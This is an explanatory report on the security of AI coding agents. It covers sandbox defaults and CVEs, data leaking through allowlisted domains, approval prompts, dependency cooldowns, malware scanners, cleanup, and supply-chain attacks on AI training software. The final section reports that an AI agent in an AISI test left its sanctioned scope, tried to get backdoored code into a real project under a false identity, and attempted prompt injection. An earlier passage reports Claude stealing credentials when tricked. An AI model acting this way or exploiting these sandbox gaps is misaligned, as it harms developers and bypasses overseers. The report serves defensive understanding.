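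Some defaults can also remove protection without the user noticing. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user has set Claude Code to quit. The same happens on Windows outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. In a session that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach domains that nobody has approved unless the user has set a strict list of allowed domains.

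The cloud products have gaps around setup. GitHub's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Codex's cloud makes a team's configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work, which protects them from poisoned tests that the agent runs later. But dependencies are also installed during setup, so an install script like the one in the Nx attack would run with access to both the secrets and the network. A team that needs a credential for setup should use one that can only download packages.

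### One malicious test suite in four setups

Suppose a project's test suite secretly searches for credentials, sends them to an attacker and tries to install a program that will start again later. A developer asks an agent to run the tests, and the model doesn't detect the attack. The table compares four setups, assuming that the isolation has no flaws and that the file sandboxes let programs read files anywhere on the machine, as the local products do by default.

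| | (a) Developer's own account | (b) File sandbox, open network | (c) File sandbox, allowlisted network | (d) Disposable machine without secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything the developer can read, including keys and other projects | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | The project and the machine's own software |
| Send | Anything to any address | Anything to any address | Anything, but only to allowed sites | The project's code, to any site the machine can reach |
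| Change | Any file the developer can change, and online accounts | Project files outside the protected settings, and online accounts | Project files outside the protected settings, and accounts on allowed sites | Anything on the machine |
| Leave behind | Programs that restart, altered settings and stolen credentials | Altered project files and stolen credentials | Altered project files and any credentials that got out | Harmful code in the agent's proposed change |

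Claude Code with its sandbox off corresponds to (a). Cursor's default and Claude Code with its sandbox on both correspond to (c), though Claude Code's list of domains starts empty. Codex on a developer's machine is stricter than (c) because its network is off. The cloud agents come close to (d) if the team gives them no secrets.

Moving from (a) to (b) prevents the test suite from installing a program in the developer's home folder, but it does not prevent the theft. Most of the attackers in the published incidents wanted credentials, so the change would have hindered them little. Anthropic makes the same point about its own sandbox and adds that an agent with network limits but unrestricted access to files could alter the system to regain network access.

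In (c), the outcome depends on which sites are allowed. If those sites only serve downloads, the credentials stay on the machine. With little effort, the developer can also block access to credential folders, so that a leak through an allowed site reveals less.

In (d), the test suite finds no credentials, and anything it installs disappears with the machine. It can still copy the project's source code. That hardly matters for an open-source library, but a private project's code may be the most valuable thing on the machine.

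The agent's work also has to leave the machine to be useful. The test suite can alter source files before the agent commits them, or print text that leads the model to write something harmful. NVIDIA's team tested its attack in similar conditions, and the unwanted delay still reached the pull request.

GitHub puts several controls on this remaining exit. As of April 2026, its cloud agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. The project's automated workflows don't start until someone with write access approves them, which keeps the agent's code from running in a CI job with secrets before anyone reads it. GitHub also scans the change for security flaws, exposed secrets and dependencies with malware advisories. InfoQ (2026) describes a similar design for agents that run inside GitHub's workflows.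 These agents have read-only access by default and can make changes only through a few controlled outputs, such as a pull request.

Such scans look mainly for known kinds of flaw and known malicious packages. They would probably miss a pause added to a program or a subtle change to a calculation, so a person has to find the problem by reading the change. If that person copies the branch to a laptop and runs the tests there, the malicious test suite is running in setup (a) again.

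### How sandboxes have failed

The clearest case of flawed isolation in vendors' advisories is CVE-2026-25725, in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. An agent needs to write in the project folder, which also contains Claude Code's own settings, so the sandbox made particular settings files read-only. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, the sandbox protected one of those files only if it already existed when Claude Code started.

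In a project without that file, malicious code inside the sandbox could create it and define a hook there. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook would run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A program confined to the task route could thus move to the settings route. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) is dated 6 February, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* recorded no exploitation as of that day.

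Bubblewrap enforced the rules it received, but those rules covered only files that already existed and missed some of the places from which Claude Code would later load settings. The current version puts an empty, read-only placeholder where a file is missing while a sandboxed command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays, and Claude Code can't save settings there until the user deletes it.

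Anthropic's list of protected files is now much longer and includes skills, MCP declarations, editor settings and git hooks. On Linux, however, the separate sandbox runtime builds its list only once, at launch, so it does not cover repositories that the agent creates or clones during the session. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review anything created during an unattended run. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens.

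Products also differ in which files and folders they protect. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* shows that Cursor protects its settings files but lets sandboxed commands write to the folders for rules, skills and helper agents. This is reasonable because developers often ask an agent to update a project's rules, but it also means that malicious code could leave instructions for a later session, even though it could not install a hook.

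Two more flaws in Claude Code involved symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another location. In one of them, CVE-2026-39861, a sandboxed command could create a link that pointed outside the project, and Claude Code's own unsandboxed process later followed the link when writing a file. According to GitLab, neither the command nor the process could have written outside the project alone. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) rates this flaw 10, the maximum severity, under one version of the standard scoring system and 7.7 under a newer one. An attacker needed to get untrusted text into the model's context to exploit the flaw reliably.

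The other flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55607*, combined links with an operation in git. An attacker could use it to overwrite files in the user's home folder, but only if the user cloned a malicious repository and ran Claude Code on it. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

In all three cases, a confined program prepared something that a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on. The IDEsaster attacks worked in much the same way, since the agent edited a file and the editor caused the damage by acting on it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in the company's own incidents, established components such as bubblewrap held up, while the newer code Anthropic had built around them failed.

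These cases support putting the whole harness inside the boundary, which leaves fewer trusted programs outside. Anthropic initially did this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The entire agent ran in a virtual machine, and no outside process could make an exception. But any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It reports that this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach.

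### When data leaves through an approved site

A network limit can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

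Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything a program can do there. It added a check that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic could do this because it controls both the agent and the server. A development team usually can't add such a check to a public code host or package registry.

Coding agents need many such sites. Cursor's built-in list includes GitHub, GitLab and several cloud storage domains. The baseline list in Docker's *Policies* covers package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. Many of these sites also accept uploads, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out. The Nx malware published its victims' credentials on GitHub, so it did not need a server of its own.

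By default, Claude Code's proxy uses the hostname a program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection. It does not inspect the encrypted content, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination. A team that needs a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it then has to run and protect that proxy.

An allowlist is still worth having. It blocks connections to an unfamiliar server, such as the one the GhostAction attackers used in 2025, and a blocked attempt can serve as a warning. GitHub's firewall reports the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it in the pull request, where a reviewer will see them. A team that has a private copy of a package registry can make its list more effective by allowing that copy instead of the public site.

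### What isolation costs

Sandboxes break some ordinary development tools. Docker does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers cannot connect from it, and on macOS git cannot connect over SSH. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which removes all of the sandbox's limits on that command's file and network access. A team whose tests need a database in Docker may therefore end up running the project's own code outside the sandbox.

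In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report a related problem in which the agent kept retrying blocked commands without changing anything. They improved its results by telling it which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, recommending that it ask for more access. That makes the sandbox practical, but it also sends more decisions back to whoever approves exceptions. In Claude Code, a rule that lets a command run without asking also lets it rerun outside the sandbox without asking.

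Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines on macOS because of their slow startup and memory use, and containers because they would have limited the agent to Linux programs. Isolation can also block a company's own security tools. Security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not see inside Claude Cowork, and the reason was the virtual machine, which kept that software out too. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

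The main benefit vendors have measured is fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, though as of February 2026 only a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the products. Neither company has published how many attacks its sandbox stopped.

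### Are approval prompts a control or a record of consent?

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic and Cursor report that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, and Betts and colleagues add that running several agents at once makes this worse.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Someone who approved everything unread would differ from the average user on only seven prompts in 100, so a vendor could hardly tell them apart by approval rate. To measure attention, the vendor would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many users refuse.

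A user who reads every approval prompt carefully still cannot catch a poisoned test suite, because the prompt does not show it. Approval prompts also do not help when the user has already accepted the attacker's request as their own. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with instructions that included stealing the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft.

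An approval prompt for running project code mostly records the user's consent. Vendors have used it that way, arguing that a user who accepted a folder had accepted everything in it. Their products have also moved away from constant prompts. Cursor withdrew its Ask Every Time mode for new users on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. In Auto-review, a classifier reviews the calls that do not run in the sandbox. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval.

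A classifier isn't subject to fatigue as a human reviewer is, and Cursor's can read the script a command would run before deciding whether to allow it. But classifiers still make mistakes. Anthropic reports that the one in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. The test behind these figures did not measure resistance to poisoned repositories.

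Prompts work better as a control when they are rare and ask something the user can judge. For example, a developer can often tell whether a test run needs to contact an unknown domain. OpenAI follows a similar approach in its own use of Codex, with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let the agent act without approval roughly twice as often as new users do, but interrupt it more often while it works. Interrupting can stop an agent that is visibly going wrong, but a test suite can send off a stolen key before anyone can react.

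## How fast is poisoning found, and how is a machine cleaned?

Isolation limits what malware can do before anyone notices it. How long the danger lasts depends on how long it takes to detect the malicious version and to make it unavailable for download. Few accounts of an attack include both times.

Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, collected times for many attacks, and Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, gives TanStack's own account. The times are less exact for PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training AI models. Hopper (2026) reports that the security company Socket flagged its two malicious versions 18 minutes after upload, but Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, says only that PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, quarantined them "within hours". Endor Labs reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*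 that it quarantined six packages within 30 minutes, but PyPI may not have removed them by then.

| Case | Time to detection | Time to removal | Who noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | About 4 hours | About 5 hours at most | Not named; someone alerted npm | Schneider |
| Checkmarx Docker image, April 2026 | Not given | About 30 minutes | Not given | Schneider |
| Checkmarx GitHub action, April 2026 | Not given | About 80 minutes | Not given | Schneider |
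| xinference packages, April 2026 | Not given | Hours after the first report | A user | Schneider |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | 18 minutes | Hours | Socket | Hopper; Costa |
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | Within 20 minutes | Hours | A researcher at StepSecurity | Linsley; Schneider |
| Microsoft's durabletask package, May 2026 | Not given | About 2 hours | Not given | Schneider |
| Nx Console editor extension, by early June 2026 | Not given | 18 minutes | Not given | Schneider |
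| Six bioinformatics packages, June 2026 | Within 30 minutes | Not given | Endor Labs | Endor Labs |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | About 11 hours | Cursor, which doesn't say how | Cursor |

Outsiders found the three fastest-detected cases. TanStack's maintainers learned of their compromise from researchers rather than their own alerts. According to InfoQ, they acknowledged that it could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not broken the project's tests.

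Users may not hear about a discovery immediately. After a community member reported the Lightning malware on the project's GitHub page, a security researcher opened a second issue to escalate the warning. An account connected with the project closed that issue within about a minute and replied with a meme telling the developer to be silent. Costa thinks an attacker probably controlled the account.

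The table is biased towards fast detection because it can include only malware that somebody found. William Woodruff, who advocates waiting before installing new versions, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

### How long should a team wait?

A release-age delay, often called a cooldown, makes a package manager refuse versions published less than a set time ago. It doesn't inspect the package. It works only if someone else finds the malware and the registry removes it before the delay ends. Counting from publication, the time during which a team could still install the malicious version is:

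remaining exposure = max(0, time to removal − delay)

With a one-hour delay on new versions, a team could still have installed the malicious versions of Nx for about four hours and of Microsoft's durabletask for about one. Removal matters more than detection here. In the TanStack case, the researcher reported the malware within 20 minutes, but a package manager that checks only a version's age would have accepted it after an hour if the registry still offered it.

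Waiting one day to install new versions would have avoided every package attack in the table with a known removal time. A seven-day delay adds protection only against attacks that take longer to discover, such as some of those Woodruff studied. Datadog Security Labs recommends a week but says one day would have blocked the malicious versions of axios in March 2026. One day therefore gives most of the benefit, while a week is reasonable for a team that rarely needs new features immediately.

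OpenAI's experience is the closest thing to a field test of a release-age delay, which the company began adding to employees' machines after the axios attack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), TanStack's malware reached two devices that did not yet have the new settings, and the attackers stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's claim that the settings would have prevented the download is its own judgement, but it fits the removal times.

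### Objections to waiting

A delay holds back urgent security fixes along with malware, so several tools make exceptions. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, lets security updates through immediately, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the delay if the installed version has a security advisory. These exceptions depend on someone having labelled the release as a security fix. They may also need configuring. Schneider warns that Renovate, another update service, can leave security updates pending if its rules are too broad. He has also seen teams turn on a delay and then follow advisories less closely, which leaves known flaws open for longer. He recommends setting deadlines, such as assessing critical flaws within 24 hours and patching them within 72.

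Another worry is that if all users delayed for a week, nobody would run the malware in that time and notice its effects. This worry is partly answered by the table, where security companies found several packages soon after publication without needing many victims. But a user reported xinference, so universal delays could make some malware harder to find.

Attackers could also publish code that does nothing suspicious until the delay has passed. Socket reports that some critics call the delay "security theater" for this reason, and that others want registries to solve the problem instead. Waiting gives scanners more time to examine the code, but that doesn't help if they can't recognise it as malicious. A delay at the registry can protect users who never change a setting. The community-run Ruby server gem.coop already offers package sources that hold back new versions for 48 hours.

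The most serious limitation of delaying new packages is that it doesn't cover every attack. In June 2026, attackers rewrote the version tags of a popular GitHub action without publishing a new package, so package managers had nothing to delay. Pinning the action to a commit hash protects against rewritten tags. Neither measure stops a developer from opening a freshly poisoned repository, as with Miasma.

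Editor extensions are only partly protected. Visual Studio Code now waits two hours before automatically updating an extension. The malicious Nx Console version was available for less time than that in Visual Studio Code's marketplace, but for 11 hours in Cursor's separate one. The delay also doesn't apply to manual updates, new installations or some trusted publishers, including OpenAI. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced scanning at publication for the Open VSX registry, which the foundation operates. In June 2026, Pluto Security (2026) linked 58 extension versions, published on that registry over about four days, to one malicious campaign.

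### Which tools support a delay?

Support spread quickly after September 2025. The table follows *package managers need to cool down*, with defaults from Schneider.

| Package manager | Language | Support for a release-age delay |
|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | Since 11.10.0; off by default |
| pnpm | JavaScript | Since 10.16; one day by default since version 11 |
| Yarn and Bun | JavaScript | Since Yarn 4.10.0 and Bun 1.3 |
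| pip, uv and Poetry | Python | Since pip 26.1, uv 0.9.17 and Poetry 2.4.0 |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since 4.0.13 |
| Hex | Elixir | Since 2.5 |
| Cargo | Rust | Experimental builds only |
| Go, Composer, NuGet, pub and conda | Go, PHP, .NET, Dart and several | Proposed |
| Maven, Gradle and Swift Package Manager | Java and Swift | No proposal found |

Update services can fill some of these gaps. Dependabot now waits three days by default, and Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an automatic upgrade. Neither delay applies when a person or agent installs a package directly from the command line.

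The delay settings are easy to get wrong. mcollina writes in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* that npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes, so a setting of 7 means a week in npm but seven minutes in pnpm. Schneider adds that pip's delay silently does nothing if the package source doesn't provide upload times, as with some company mirrors. Dependabot can misjudge the age of a GitHub action because it uses the date of the tagged commit, so an action released yesterday from a 100-day-old commit would pass a seven-day delay.

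A delay applies when the package manager chooses a version. If a project's lockfile already names a malicious version, installing from that lockfile bypasses the delay. The delay is most useful for installations outside the lockfile, such as when an agent downloads a tool for a single task.

### How accurate are scanners?

A delay gives scanners time, so its value depends partly on what they can recognise. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for whole repositories. It first finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections. It then traces backwards to collect the code that leads to each call, and asks a language model to judge only that extract.

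MalTotal achieved an average F1 score of 93.1% across five programming languages. F1 combines the share of malicious projects found with the share of alerts that are correct. The score depends on how much malware the test contains, so a team can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect among ordinary projects. In a separate search of 120,000 GitHub repositories, MalTotal found 564 previously unknown malicious ones, at a total cost of $338. That is about one in 213, not counting known malware or any the scanner missed.

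The researchers' pilot study suggests why asking a model to read an entire project is a poor check. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an older model, 50 malicious JavaScript projects. Seven were too long for its context window, and it missed the malware in seven of the other 43. When people had picked out the malicious code beforehand, it missed only one of the 50. A real scanner has to find that code itself, so the second result is close to a best case. Newer models can read more text at once, but the malicious part may still be a few lines among thousands.

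Scanners for skills have to check both prose and code. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches each skill for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a model. In a test with 1,650 files, of which 9.1% were malicious, it caught 76.9% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two older tools, SkillScanner and ClawVet, wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%.

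If 2% of 10,000 skills were malicious, as Snyk's count on ClawHub suggests, SkillGate would flag about 154 of the 200 malicious skills and about 111 harmless ones. More than half of its alerts would be real, compared with about one in 13 for Sentry's scanner. But SkillGate would miss about 46 malicious skills, while Sentry's scanner would miss about three. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different skills.

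Yang and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about SkillGate or its rules, but they have published the rules, so a determined attacker could study them. By default, SkillGate passes the model only files that match a pattern, and two thirds of the files in the test matched none. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### Cleaning up after an infection

The Lightning maintainers' advisory, published as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), tells anyone who installed or ran an affected version to assume that the environment may be compromised. The other affected companies give more detailed guidance on what to do next.

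The team should first isolate the machine so the malware can't send out more data or receive commands. OpenAI isolated the affected employees' devices and accounts, ended their login sessions and temporarily restricted code deployment. Ending sessions matters because an attacker with a stolen session may not need a password.

The team needs to preserve evidence before erasing anything, because the machine's files and logs may be the only record of which credentials the malware could read. Company-wide logs also help. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the software company gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit.

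Advice differs on whether to rebuild the machine. The Lightning maintainers recommend rebuilding from a known clean state. Cursor gave users scripts to remove the malware that came from its marketplace and told them to assess whether they needed to rebuild. The malware's background scripts kept running after an uninstall and retried their connection to the attacker about every 60 seconds. The security company Sophos also recommends removing these scripts (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). A removal script is quicker, but it removes only what its author knows about, so rebuilding is safer for a machine that holds valuable credentials.

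Credentials need replacing at once, and Cursor advises doing this from a trusted system. Malware on the infected machine could steal the new credentials too. Every credential the machine could reach should be replaced, even if there is no sign that the attacker took it. Cursor warned that the attacker might have read credentials later through the backdoor.

A company replacing its credentials can easily miss one. Grafana Labs detected suspicious activity on the day of the TanStack attack and replaced a large number of GitHub tokens, according to Schneider. The attackers used one token it had missed to keep reading its repositories, and sent a ransom demand five days later. Replacing credentials can also affect customers. OpenAI's attackers reached repositories containing the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and required everyone using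 its macOS apps to update.

Finally, the team has to search its repositories, because opening a poisoned project can reinfect a clean machine. According to SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised*, the Lightning malware could add files to as many as 50 branches of every repository the victim could change. These files included altered Claude Code settings and a Visual Studio Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. The commits used the author name "claude", so a reviewer might have mistaken them for an agent's ordinary work.

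The search should therefore cover all branches and look for unexpected changes to instruction files and the `.vscode` and `.claude` folders, whoever appears to have made them. Schneider reports that in the June attack on the GitHub action, the worm added a session-start hook for Claude Code and hidden instructions for Cursor and Copilot on developers' machines. Reviewers need a viewer that shows hidden characters, and they should inspect the files without opening the project in an editor or agent set to trust it.

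## What is different about AI training and infrastructure code?

A team can rebuild an infected machine and replace the credentials it held, but that may not be enough if the machine also ran code for training an AI model. A change to that code can affect what the model learns, and repairing the code later doesn't undo the effect on a model that has already been trained.

### What training code controls

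Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The software around this process controls what the model learns from and who can change the model.

| Part | What it controls | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Which examples the model sees, and how often | Teach the model something nobody chose |
| Reward code | The score each answer earns in reinforcement learning, where the model learns to produce higher-scoring answers | Train the model towards the wrong behaviour |
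| Evaluation code | The test results people use to decide whether to continue or release | Make a faulty model look sound |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights, used to resume training or release the model | Replace the model with a different one |
| Cluster credentials | Access to the computers, the data and the stored weights | Let an outsider copy the model or change any other part |

OpenAI researchers led by Daniel Ziegler described an accident with reward code in 2019. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. The training maximised

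R = r − β × D

where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and β sets the penalty for drifting. A change to the code reversed some signs, so the training in effect maximised −r − β × D. The model still wrote fluent English but now sought the worst possible ratings. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote little else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

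Ordinary software tests would probably have missed the reversed sign, because they check whether functions return the right kind of value and programs finish without errors, and code with a reversed sign can pass both checks. A reviewer might have found the mistake in the code, but nobody can find it by reading the model's weights. An attacker who wanted the same result would need to make only a small change, which could look like an accident.

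Faults in training code are also harder to repair. A developer can patch ordinary software and rebuild it, often in minutes. A team that corrects its reward code still has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, if it knows which one that is, and pay for the training again. The team also can't easily check for tampering by rebuilding independently and comparing the results, which could have exposed the tampering at TanStack and SolarWinds. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat just for a comparison, and small differences in the order of calculations usually give two runs different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

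Checkpoints can also contain programs. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, traditionally saved checkpoints in a format that could run code when loaded. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to load anything except weights and other simple data. Projects that use older versions or switch off this protection are still exposed.

### How much of this work agents do

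OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

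These are shares of the tasks researchers gave to agents, so they do not mean that agents did 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, which could explain part of the increase.

Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring can be risky because an agent needs some access to the training cluster to do it, and more if it may also restart a failed run.

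The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per day. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of the researchers had an average of at least four agents running at once. Nobody can read 46 hours of agent activity in a day, so researchers must rely on summaries, tests or other agents to check much of it.

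Use is still growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures it by what the agents would cost at public prices. On that measure, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Some of the rise may come from using more expensive models.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate deserves some caution because Claude produced some of the ratings behind it.

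### Attacks on the software that AI projects use

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI named torchtriton, the same name as a component of PyTorch's experimental nightly version. PyTorch kept the real component on its own package server, but the installer gave priority to the PyPI copy. Linux users who installed the nightly version with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received the attacker's package, which collected files from the user's home folder, including login keys, and information about the machine.

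The PyTorch team said that the malicious code ran only if a program explicitly imported the component, and that the stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. A person claiming responsibility said they were doing security research and had deleted the data, but no outsider could verify this. PyTorch renamed the component and reserved the new name on PyPI.

The security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan later showed that an outsider could have tampered with PyTorch itself. In the summer of 2023 they gained control of its build runners, as they described in January 2024. PyTorch required approval only for a newcomer's first workflow, so they began by getting a small correction accepted. The runners were reused after each job, which let the researchers collect credentials from later jobs. With these, they could have uploaded altered PyTorch releases. They reported the problem to Meta,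 PyTorch's original developer, without publishing any malicious version.

LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects software to models from many companies, so it often holds a team's keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They appeared to contain code that steals cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

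LiteLLM believed the attack began with Trivy, a compromised security scanner in its CI pipeline. Initial evidence suggested that the attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies.

A developer could install LiteLLM unknowingly, as a dependency of another tool. *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026), an account on a personal website, says that Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing an MCP plugin for Cursor that automatically installed LiteLLM, and McMahon's machine ran out of memory. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the first warning. The malware might have gone undetected for longer if it had used less memory.

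On 30 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the training framework PyTorch Lightning. According to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026), the malware looked for credentials on developers' machines, CI runners and three major cloud services. If it found credentials for publishing npm packages, it infected those packages, so a Python training library could spread malware to unrelated JavaScript projects.

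Semgrep writes in one place that installing the package was enough to activate the malware, but elsewhere describes the malware as starting when a program imports the library. If it started on import, disabling install scripts would not have stopped it, and it would have started inside the process that trains the model, with access to the data and weights there. The malware's known purpose was to steal credentials and spread.

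Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account. The maintainers' advisory, republished by OSV, still listed the cause as under investigation when it was last updated on 12 May.

LiteLLM had meanwhile replaced its release pipeline with one that had isolated environments and stronger security checks, and had begun signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026 this pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. According to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious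 packages and to approve them.

This time the official Docker images were malicious too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the PyPI package was available for an hour and 44 minutes, and that Docker labels such as "latest" pointed to infected images for almost an hour after that. The malware started with every Python program on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM, so on a shared research server it could have started alongside a colleague's training run. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, points out that nobody knows how many systems installed the malicious version.

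### What OpenAI says happened to it

OpenAI has disclosed two incidents in which malicious packages reached its systems. The table is based on OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and its later statement on TanStack.

| | Axios, 31 March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | A GitHub workflow used for signing macOS apps | Two employees' devices |
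| What it could reach | The certificate that identifies OpenAI's macOS apps as genuine | Some internal source code repositories, which included certificates for several platforms |
| What OpenAI says attackers took | Probably not the certificate | A limited number of credentials, but no other information or code |
| Where OpenAI found no evidence of harm | User data, its systems and intellectual property, and its published software | User data, production systems, intellectual property and its published software |
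| Customers' passwords and API keys | Not affected | Not affected |
| When OpenAI planned to revoke the old macOS certificate | 8 May | 12 June |

In the first incident, attackers had used a hijacked developer account to publish malicious versions of axios, the JavaScript library for network requests. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group. OpenAI's workflow used a movable tag instead of a commit hash and had no minimum waiting period before installing new releases. The company judged from the timing of the job that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway.

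When the TanStack malware arrived, OpenAI was still rolling out software to check the provenance of new packages and delays on installing new releases, and had not yet updated the two affected devices. It was the second time in about six weeks that malware had come within reach of OpenAI's signing certificates.

A stolen certificate could have helped an attacker pass off a fake version of Codex as genuine. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this and worked with Apple to block new approvals of software signed with the old certificate. An outside forensics company helped investigate both incidents, but the public evidence about their extent comes from OpenAI. Neither statement specifically mentions training code or model weights.

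### When the agent is the attacker

Outsiders wrote the malicious code in these incidents, but in July 2026 an AI agent wrote some itself and tried to get it into a real open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set the agent a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

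Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The comparison is unreliable because some later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It had wrongly concluded that the project's software would update itself on a machine in the exercise. The agent submitted the code with a working bug fix and used a false identity to vouch for it. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. If accepted, the code would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later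 downloaded its installers.

The agent also attempted indirect prompt injection against other people's coding agents.

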